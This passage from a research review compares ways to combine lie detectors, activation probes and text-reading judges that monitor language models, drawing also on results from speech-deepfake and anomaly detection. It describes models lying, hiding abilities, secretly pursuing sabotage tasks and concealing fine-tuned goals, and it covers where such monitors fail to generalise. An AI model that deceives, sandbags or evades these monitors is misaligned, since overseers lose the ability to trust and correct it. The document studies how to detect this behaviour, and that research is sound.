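*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows programme, provides the clearest evidence that labels from familiar lies do not carry over to other lies. The researchers built twelve settings in which models lie without being trained to. In some, a model plays a company's spokesperson and denies a fact that it states correctly elsewhere. In others, it hides an ability, agrees with a user's mistake, or gives a false account of how it reached an answer. The settings produced about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

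The researchers labeled each response by recording the model's answer to a neutral question, then checking whether it contradicted that answer under pressure. GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with access to the ground truth and changed about a quarter of the labels. A human annotator's agreement with GPT-5 ranged from 60% to 100% across categories, each with at most ten examples.

Hopkins and colleagues then fine-tuned Gemma 3 models to answer whether a transcript contained a lie. They trained on half of the lie types, with about 5,000 examples per group of settings, and tested on the other half.

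| Detector | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, familiar kinds of lie | 0.95 |
| Gemma 3, fine-tuned, unfamiliar kinds of lie | 0.70–0.75 |
| Gemma-3-27B, prompted only | 0.46–0.80 |
| Qwen3-235B, prompted only | 0.98–0.99 |

Fine-tuning raised the detectors' AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on familiar lies, but on unfamiliar ones they barely beat the same models with a simple prompt. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, and further training did not close the gap in performance between familiar and unfamiliar lies.

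The 0.98 to 0.99 for Qwen3-235B shows how well prompting can work, but it is not directly comparable with the Gemma detectors' scores, because Qwen3-235B is a much larger model and the models were judging their own lies. The researchers also tried fine-tuning Qwen3-235B, but the results were inconclusive, partly because prompting left so little room for improvement.

Detectors transferred between lies that were similar on the surface. A detector trained on false claims of being unable to handle ASCII text also worked on a model that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve a claimed inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not transfer to roleplay, and detectors trained on other kinds of lies almost never caught models hiding their abilities.

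These experiments trained whole detectors, not ensemble weights, and a handful of weights can memorise far less of a setting's surface features. But if a developer combined the fine-tuned and prompted Gemma detectors and calibrated the weights on familiar lies, the fine-tuned detector would score 0.95 and the prompted one would usually do much worse. The learned weights would therefore strongly favour the fine-tuned detector, although the two are about equally good on unfamiliar lies.

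The evidence is mixed on whether training on several kinds of lie helps detectors catch unfamiliar ones. Hopkins and colleagues found that combining datasets did not improve detection of unfamiliar lies. In tests by Al Zami and colleagues, a probe trained on five datasets had a mean AUROC of 0.850 on the one left out, compared with 0.732 for probes trained on a single dataset. Ying and colleagues trained on every kind of lie in their study and got high performance on all of them, but this left no unfamiliar kind to test.

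### The mix of fakes in a speech-deepfake test

Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, built five small detectors, each for one flaw of synthetic speech, such as unnatural jumps in pitch. They converted each detector's score into a log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable the score is for fake speech than for real speech, and added the five results. They varied the source and the number of calibration examples separately.

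In the better of their two conversion methods, the ratio is a·s + b, with

a = (μ(fake) − μ(real)) / σ²

where the μ's are the detector's mean scores on fake and real calibration examples and σ is fixed at 0.5. The slope a is in effect the detector's weight in the sum. The method learns each weight separately, so it ignores any overlap between detectors.

Negroni and colleagues tried four sources of fake examples, in five sizes from 10 to 1,000 recordings per attack (a particular speech-synthesis system):

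- Real speech altered to contain each detector's flaw.
- Attacks from a 2015 collection, with one matching attack for each detector.
- Attacks from a 2019 collection, again with one matching attack for each detector.
- The same 2019 attacks pooled, so that every detector learned from all of them.

They scored the log-likelihood ratios on a scale where lower is better and always answering "no evidence either way" scores 1. Only the pooled set brought the score below 1, while the other three sources failed to do so even with 1,000 recordings per attack. The size of the pooled set hardly mattered, and the best score, 0.638, came from just 50 recordings per attack.

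Training on the 2019 attacks failed when each detector learned from a single attack and worked when every detector learned from all of them, so it mattered how the attacks were assigned to detectors, not just which attacks were collected. A likely reason is that a detector calibrated only on fakes with the one flaw it looks for treats the absence of that flaw as strong evidence of real speech. When a fake has a different flaw, that detector's score can cancel out the score of the detector that recognises it.

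The test somewhat favoured the pooled set, because the test recordings also came from the 2019 collection and three of the test's ten attacks were in the calibration set. Even with the best mix, the ensemble was not very accurate. At the threshold where its two error rates were equal, it missed 19.8% of fakes and falsely flagged 19.8% of real recordings.

The researchers also trained a small network to choose different weights for each recording. Its error rate was 21.5% and its cost was 0.907, both worse than the simple sum's. The network had learned from altered real speech, so its weights suited artificial fakes better than the fakes in the test.

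A sixth detector, which looked only at the length of silences, cut the error rate to about 12%. Negroni and colleagues added it to demonstrate a flaw in the dataset, where silences differ between real and fake recordings. Weights fitted on that dataset would favour this detector even though it might be useless on others.

### Equal and learned combinations of layers

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, compared probes that combine a model's layers in different ways. Half of the 163,016 transcripts in their dataset contain a statement that contradicts something the model has reason to believe. After setting some transcripts aside, they trained probes on up to 152,980 of them. They tested these probes on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which AI agents do a task for a user while some secretly pursue a second task.

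All the probes use activations from six layers. Two of the four types, one linear and the other a small neural network, fit a separate probe to each layer and average the probabilities with equal weights. A rule drops any layer whose training loss is 0.6 or more (guessing gives 0.69), but it dropped none in the final probes.

The other two types learn how to combine the layers. The covariance probe joins the activations from all six layers and measures how they vary together across the text. The axial probe is a small transformer that learns which tokens and layers to attend to. The table shows how the four types performed on the agent Kimi K3 and how much AUROC each gained when the training set grew from 39,000 to 152,980 examples.

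| | Linear | Small neural network | Covariance | Axial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combination of layers | Equal average | Equal average | Learned | Learned |
| Text read | One token | One token | Last user and assistant turns | Last user and assistant turns |
| Parameters, Kimi K3 | 43,000 | 11.0 million | 5.5 million | 8.1 million |
| AUROC, Kimi K3 | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Gain from more data, Kimi K3 | +0.007 | +0.175 | +0.002 | +0.026 |
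| Gain, Qwen3.5-397B | +0.003 | +0.006 | +0.007 | +0.010 |
| Gain, Nemotron-3 Ultra | +0.004 | +0.005 | +0.0005 | +0.004 |

On the larger models other than Kimi K3, the four types were within 0.05 of one another. At a 1% false-positive rate, a probe with a learned combination of layers caught the most sabotage on seven of the nine models tested. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the equally weighted average of linear probes did best.

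More data improved every probe, though most gains were below 0.01. The neural network's gain of 0.175 on Kimi K3 is probably not typical, because it comes from a single draw of 39,000 examples and the researchers had tuned the training settings on Qwen, where they suited this type of probe better. With only 3,000 examples, results varied widely between draws, and they varied most for the axial probe, the largest of the four on most models.

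The results do not isolate the effect of learning the layer weights. The linear probe has far fewer parameters than the others and reads only one token, while the covariance and axial probes read whole turns. Size alone can't explain the difference on Kimi K3, since the neural network has twice as many parameters as the covariance probe and did worse. But the advantage could come entirely from reading more text. The linear probes were also still improving at the highest learning rate tried, so better training might narrow the gap.

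A clean test would keep the six linear probes fixed and compare the average of their scores with a logistic regression on those scores. With 150,000 examples and seven coefficients, estimation error would be negligible. The remaining risk would be that the layers that work best on the training lies might not work best on the agents' lies, as happened with layers 20 and 40 on Liars' Bench.

In an experiment closer to this, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*) added layers to a probe one at a time and combined them with a small trained network. They used 100 to 3,000 examples per model. Adding layers did not always help on kinds of lie absent from the training data.

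Hollinsworth and colleagues got much better transfer than Hopkins and colleagues, even though their training transcripts were mostly artificial. One reason may be that training resembled use. About three quarters of the training transcripts end with an added question such as "Did you answer accurately?", and the researchers asked the agent a similar question after each step before reading its activations. Halving the number of training sources had little effect. With 39,000 examples, using 14 sources instead of all 28 changed the mean AUROC by at most 0.005.

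### Merging probes with text-reading judges

We found no study from 2025 or 2026 that combines probe and judge scores and compares a plain average with fitted weights. The closest results cover only equal weights.

In July 2026, 19 teams competed to build the best lie detector in a contest called Aletheia's Quest. The entry in EleutherAI's *aletheia retrospective* (2026) combined two scores with equal weight. One came from a small judge that checked the transcript for false claims. The other came from the suspect model, which reviewed its own conversation in the role of an outside auditor and rated whether the last reply was honest. The entry added a probe's score only when the transcript involved tools and the judge found no claims to check.

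This entry had a mean AUROC of 0.945 on the contest's two validation sets, Iris and Notus, compared with 0.926 for EleutherAI's best entry without access to the suspect model's internals. It scored higher in five of the six combinations of model and dataset and 0.018 lower in the sixth. The team tuned its methods using scores on these datasets, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

Two of the contest's baseline detectors did well on one dataset and performed near chance on another. On Iris with Qwen 3.5, one baseline probe had an AUROC of 0.989 and the baseline judge had 0.964. On Notus, with the same family of models, they had 0.480 and 0.526, so weights fitted on Iris would have combined two useless detectors there. The same type of probe had an AUROC of only 0.479 on Iris with Nemotron, so weights fitted for Qwen 3.5 would also have been wrong for Nemotron.

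The detector that deserves more weight can change when researchers train better probes. In *"Did you lie?"*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) tested detectors on models fine-tuned to hide a goal and deny having it. Their probes did poorly, but a judge that read the models' reasoning still did well. Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested their axial probe on seven of these models and one of their own, without showing it the reasoning, and got AUROCs between 0.90 and 0.997 on five of the eight.

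Equal weights can also do harm when one detector fails. Al Zami and colleagues added two scores that need no labelled lies. The first measures how closely the model's activations resemble those it has when playing deceptive characters. The second compares them with activations from false denials of knowledge. They standardised both scores on honest answers and fixed the equal weights in advance.

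On Llama, the sum of the two scores had a mean AUROC of 0.906 over five kinds of lie, compared with 0.899 for the first score alone, a difference within the noise. At a threshold that flagged 1% of honest answers, the sum caught 38% of lies, while the first score alone caught 47%. The sum did worse there because the second score caught only 21% by itself.

On a separate set of lies by the model Gemma, the second score tended to rank lies below honest responses, with an AUROC of 0.236. The sum reached only 0.625, while an ordinary trained probe reached 0.932. Testing on a few labelled lies, even instructed ones, would have been enough to give a warning, because the second score also tended to rank Gemma's instructed lies below honest responses (AUROC 0.277).

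## Anomaly detectors: combining scores without labelled failures

Developers may have no labelled example of the failure they fear, but they usually have thousands of ordinary cases. An anomaly detector needs only those, because it scores how far a new case departs from normal ones. Ordinary cases are also enough to standardise the scores and set a threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. But they don't show which detectors would react to a failure, so developers can't use them to fit weights for detecting it. Developers must either choose a combining rule in advance or judge the detectors by how their scores relate to one another. Most of the evidence on these options comes from fields outside AI safety, such as banking and particle physics.

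### When only one detector reacts

Suppose five detectors have standardised scores that are independent and normally distributed on ordinary cases. Only the first detector reacts to anomaly A, while all five react weakly to anomaly B.

| | Scores | Average | Ordinary cases with a higher average | Maximum | Ordinary cases with a higher maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly A | 4.0, 0.2, −0.5, 0.3, −0.4 | 0.72 | 5.4% | 4.0 | 0.02% |
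| Anomaly B | 1.4, 1.1, 1.6, 0.9, 1.5 | 1.30 | 0.2% | 1.6 | 25% |

At a 1% false-positive rate, the average misses A because four unremarkable scores dilute the one high score. The maximum catches A easily but misses B.

The next table gives the share of anomalies that each rule catches at the same 1% setting. Each anomaly raises the scores of some of the five detectors by 3 standard deviations on average and leaves the others unchanged.

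| Detectors that react | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 16% | 64% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Maximum | 55% | 80% | 91% | 96% | 98% |

Taking the maximum of the detectors' scores works better if one or two detectors react to a failure, and averaging the scores works better if three or more do. A developer who has never seen the failure can't know how many will react.

Real detectors are also less well behaved than these five, and a single noisy one can determine the maximum for many ordinary cases. Charu Aggarwal and Saket Sathe developed much of the theory of outlier ensembles, the field's name for sets of anomaly detectors. *DCSO* (2019) summarises Aggarwal's findings on the two rules: averaging improves results only a little, while the maximum is riskier but can gain more. A compromise is to split the detectors into random groups, take the maximum within each group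 and average the maxima. *LSCP* (2018) reports AUROCs for all three rules on these medical datasets, among others:

| | Average | Maximum | Average of maxima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid disease | 0.764 | 0.777 | 0.773 |
| Arrhythmia | 0.776 | 0.766 | 0.769 |
| Breast cancer | 0.736 | 0.659 | 0.684 |

The maximum gained 0.013 on the first dataset and lost 0.077 on the last. The compromise was in between every time.

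AUROC may understate how well the maximum score works as an alarm. Alves, Almeida and Pimentel (2026), in *Ensemble Learning with Unsupervised and Semi-Supervised Models for New Physics Searches*, searched simulated particle collisions for rare events, with one for every 200 ordinary events. The maximum did not have a competitive AUROC, but it was among the five best methods at false-positive rates of 10% and 1%.

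### Dropping poor detectors without labels

Both rules improve when the developer removes useless detectors. *Less is More* (Rayana and Akoglu, 2015) describes SELECT, a method that tries to recognise poor detectors without labels. One test used four years of emails from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Five detection methods, each applied to sent and to received mail, are counted here as ten detectors. They scored 700 working days for unusual changes in who wrote to whom, and Rayana and Akoglu compared the scores with a list of events such as changes of chief executive.

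The better of SELECT's two strategies has three steps:

1. It converts each detector's scores into yes-or-no labels and takes a majority vote, which gives a list of presumed anomalies.
2. For each presumed anomaly, it sorts the detectors by how high they rank that day. It then finds the cut-off above which the agreement is least likely to be chance, and gives every detector below it a mark.
3. It divides the marked detectors into two groups and drops the group with more marks.

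Rayana and Akoglu measured accuracy by average precision, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect detector. The ten detectors scored between 0.06 and 0.73, and SELECT kept exactly the five most accurate. Its final ranking scored 0.79, compared with 0.71 for an ensemble that used everything and 0.73 for the best single detector. SELECT produces this ranking by merging the results of several combination rules, some of which it can also drop, rather than by taking a plain average.

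Using fewer detectors doesn't explain the gain by itself. A hundred random ensembles of the same size scored 0.55 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.14. The strategy also beat the full ensemble in all eight settings that Rayana and Akoglu summarise, by 0.01 to 0.24. The largest gain came when they added ten less informative detectors to the Enron test, which lowered the full ensemble's score from 0.71 to 0.54 but SELECT's only from 0.79 to 0.78.

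The Enron results also help explain when the maximum works. With one way of converting scores to probabilities, the results were as follows:

| | All ten detectors | Five selected detectors |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.53 | 0.62 |
| Maximum | 0.33 | 0.74 |

Taking the maximum score worked better than the other rule only when the set had no poor detectors. The maximum also depends heavily on a good common scale, since it scored only 0.02 on both sets with another conversion method.

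In 2012, Erich Schubert, Arthur Zimek and colleagues proposed the opposite approach, an ensemble that favours detectors that disagree with one another, since independent errors tend to cancel. But a detector that produces pure noise also disagrees with all the others. In the Enron test, the ensemble scored 0.63 because it left out two of the three most accurate detectors.

SELECT has the reverse weakness. If only one detector reacts to a failure, as with anomaly A, the majority vote will not list that failure as an anomaly, and SELECT may then drop that detector.

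### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Agreement can also provide weights. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a procedure for estimating the error rates of several observers when nobody knows the right answers. Applied to detectors that answer yes or no, a simplified version works like this:

1. Take the majority vote as provisional labels.
2. Use these labels to estimate each detector's sensitivity ψ, the share of bad cases it flags, and its specificity η, the share of good cases it passes.
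3. Relabel every case by a weighted vote, in which each detector has the weight log[ψη / ((1 − ψ)(1 − η))].
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the labels stop changing.

A detector that is right 90% of the time in both classes gets a weight of 4.4, one that is right 70% of the time gets 1.7, and one that is right 50% of the time gets 0. The procedure can settle on a poor solution if the majority vote is a bad starting point.

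Parisi and colleagues avoid the need for a starting point by working from the covariances between detectors. They assume that errors are independent within each class: among good cases, a mistake by one detector makes a mistake by another no more likely, and the same holds among bad cases. If the detectors answer +1 or −1, the covariance between detectors i and j is then

cov(i, j) = (2πᵢ − 1)(2πⱼ − 1)(1 − b²)

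where π is a detector's balanced accuracy, the mean of ψ and η, and b is the share of bad cases minus the share of good ones. With three detectors, the developer can solve for each one:

(2π₁ − 1)²(1 − b²) = cov(1, 2) × cov(1, 3) / cov(2, 3)

Suppose half the cases are bad and the covariances are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The right-hand side is 0.64, so 2π₁ − 1 is 0.8 and the first detector's balanced accuracy is 0.9. The same calculation gives 0.8 and 0.7 for the other two. Each detector's weight is proportional to its 2π − 1. The method also requires the assumption that most detectors are better than chance, because reversing every detector's output would leave the covariances unchanged.

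### Rare failures and shared flaws

When only 1% of cases are bad, the factor 1 − b² is about 0.04, so the covariances that carry the information are close to zero. In the example, estimating the smallest covariance with a standard error of 20% takes about 400 unlabelled cases when half are bad, and about 156,000 when 1% are bad, by Parisi and colleagues' formula for the sampling error. Collecting that many may be practical, since nobody has to label them.

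More cases don't help if two detectors share a flaw. Suppose the second and third detectors both tend to misjudge long outputs. In each class, they are both wrong on 12% of cases, instead of the 6% expected if their errors were independent. This adds 0.24 to their covariance, no matter how rare failures are. The table shows the weights the method would assign with unlimited data.

| Detector's true balanced accuracy | Independent errors | Shared flaw, 50% bad cases | Shared flaw, 1% bad cases |
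|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 44% | 29% | 3% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 43% | 58% |
| 0.7 | 22% | 29% | 39% |

When failures are rare, the best detector gets almost no weight. Equal weights would be much safer. Barrios and Barrios saw a milder form of this problem when agreement weighting gave the lowest weight to the one model unrelated to the others.

Parisi and colleagues also worked out when detectors that share a wrong target dominate the ensemble. If that target is unrelated to the truth, the method gives the group no weight as long as the sum of (2ξ − 1)² over its members is smaller than the sum of (2π − 1)² over the other detectors. Here ξ is how accurately a member matches the group's target, and π is a detector's balanced accuracy against the truth. Three near-copies that match their target 95% of the time have a sum of 2.43, while seven independent detectors with a balanced accuracy of 0.7 have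 a sum of 1.12. The three copies would therefore get all the weight, compared with 30% in a plain average.

Later methods try to allow for shared errors. *Ranking and Combining Latent Structured Predictive Scores without Labeled Data* (Afshar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) models the dependence between detectors with continuous scores. L-SML sorts detectors into groups that seem to share errors, combines the detectors within each group and then combines the groups.

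Alves and colleagues compared L-SML and two other agreement-based methods with simpler rules, using about twenty detectors and seven physics scenarios. They ranked all methods by AUROC and gave each a score that combines its average rank with how much its rank varied, where lower is better. The table compares the plain average of the detectors' rankings with SUMMA, which weights the same rankings by agreement.

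| Detectors combined | Plain average of rankings | Agreement weights (SUMMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering methods | 0.793 | 0.762 |
| Outlier detectors trained on ordinary events | 0.547 | 0.572 |
| All | 0.605 | 0.573 |

Agreement weights came out ahead in two of the three comparisons, but only by small margins, so they added little to a plain average. L-SML and a similar method had the worst average ranks in the second comparison. Both use only yes-or-no decisions, which discards much of the information needed to rank events, so their poor results may not be due to the weights.

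In most scenarios, the best single detector beat every ensemble, but the best detector varied between scenarios. The local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a case is with how isolated its neighbours are, was among the best in most scenarios. In one of the easier scenarios, though, its AUROC was about 0.8, while most other detectors reached about 0.9. The ensembles' ranks varied less across scenarios, which matters when nobody knows what the anomaly will look like.

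### A bank's reweighted ensemble

Peysakhovich and Sieradzki (2026), in *How to spot outliers*, found that weighting all their detection methods equally worked much worse than using a smaller, reweighted set. Their data were daily risk calculations for 183 credit-derivative trades at the bank UBS, over 129 trading days in 2025. The records contained no verified errors, so the researchers inserted up to eight types of artificial error into the last 40 days. These included reversed signs, values multiplied by 100 and values frozen for three days.

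They began with six methods at equal weights, then dropped some and tuned the weights and the combination rule separately for each dataset.

| | Inserted errors | F1, best single method | F1, tuned ensemble | AUROC, best single method | AUROC, tuned ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to single credit curves | 232 | 60% | 75% | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| Sensitivity to credit indices | 130 | 66% | 75% | 0.926 | 0.979 |
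| Present value | 278 | 65% | 73% | 0.862 | 0.919 |
| Profit and loss | 268 | 51% | 61% | 0.820 | 0.836 |

The tuned ensemble's F1 was 10 to 35 points higher than that of an ensemble that weighted all methods equally. The tuned ensemble beat the best single method by at most 15 points, so the equal-weight ensemble must have scored at least 20 points below the best single method on one dataset.

These margins overstate the benefit of tuning, because Peysakhovich and Sieradzki used the same labelled errors to choose the configuration and to score it. With 232 errors, an F1 of 75% has a standard error of roughly 2 to 3 points, so luck in choosing among configurations could explain a few points, but probably not 35. A more serious concern is that the researchers designed the errors themselves, so the configuration is tuned to those types of error, and real failures may look different.

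The results also don't separate the effect of dropping methods from the effect of weighting them. The researchers excluded the local outlier factor from every final ensemble, and their results table lists only four or five methods per dataset. For profit and loss, they report that a vote requiring three quarters of the methods to agree worked better than a weighted average. The vote weighted the remaining methods equally, so unequal weights were not needed there.

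Two other features may have contributed. One is a filter that flags any value unchanged from the day before. It caught every frozen value, while the six statistical methods caught none, so part of the lead over single methods comes from this filter and not from combining scores. Peysakhovich and Sieradzki don't report whether the equal-weight version included it.

The framework converts scores to percentiles and raises a red flag if their average is at least 0.95. It also raises a red flag whenever at least three methods do so individually, whatever the average. If one of five methods puts a case at the 100th percentile and the other four put it at the 50th, the average is 0.60, and the framework marks the case green. Equal weights may therefore have failed partly because the average hid errors that only some methods could detect. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the loss, but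 the researchers report no AUROC for the equal-weight version.

### Combining p-values

A rule can also react both to one extreme score and to several moderately high ones. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, do this by converting each detector's score into a p-value. They compare the score with those of n reference questions that the language model answered correctly:

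p = (1 + number of reference questions that score at least as high) / (1 + n)

If nine of 1,000 reference questions score at least as high as a new answer, the answer's p-value is about 0.01. Converting scores to p-values puts all detectors on the same scale, however their scores are distributed.

For K detectors, the method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest. It flags the answer if, for any j from 1 to K, the j-th smallest p-value is at most

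(α / c) × j / K, where c = (1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)

Here α is the target false-alarm rate, c allows for dependence between the detectors, and ε is a small margin for the limited size of the reference set. With four detectors, a target of 10% and a negligible ε, the four limits are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. The method flags an answer if at least one detector has a p-value of 0.012 or less, at least two have p-values of 0.024 or less, and so on for the other two limits, with any one of these conditions being enough.

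This method needs labels only for correct answers. Li and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each question, compared them with a reference answer, and counted the question as correct if at least 18 matched. But the reference set of correct answers has to be clean. If 2% of it consisted of unnoticed hallucinations that scored above all the correct answers, a new hallucination with a score in the same range could have a p-value of up to about 0.02. One detector alone would then miss about four in ten such hallucinations.

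In theory, the method keeps false alarms below the target with high probability if the reference set is large enough. The main experiments used 1,000 questions, which is too few for a strong guarantee, so Li and colleagues adjusted the limits until the false-alarm rate was 10%. They combined four scores that measure how much a model's sampled answers differ. The table shows the share of hallucinations caught at that false-alarm rate across four language models and two question sets.

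| | Mean of eight results | Lowest result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined p-values | 76% | 57% |
| Spectral eigenvalue | 75% | 61% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 75% | 56% |
| Semantic entropy | 67% | 51% |
| Lexical similarity | 53% | 30% |

The combination performed best in only three of the eight cases. Always using the spectral eigenvalue, which measures how far the answers split into groups with different meanings, would have worked almost as well as the combination. But a developer without labelled hallucinations would not have known to pick that score over lexical similarity, which compares the answers' wording and caught far fewer hallucinations.

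The detectors differed even more on maths problems. The spectral eigenvalue caught 92% to 97% of hallucinations, while lexical similarity caught none at the 10% setting, despite an AUROC between 0.75 and 0.85. The combination still caught 86% to 93%, so one useless detector out of four did limited damage. Li and colleagues didn't test a plain average, a maximum or learned weights on the same scores.

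The same rule could combine anomaly scores from a model's activations. Magesh and colleagues developed the rule in 2023 to recognise inputs unlike a network's training data, a task in which the scores often come from hidden layers. Li and colleagues used only output scores, because activations are unavailable for many language models and computing scores from them can take a lot of computation. The two activation scores of Al Zami and colleagues, which need no labelled lies, would be a good test of the rule.
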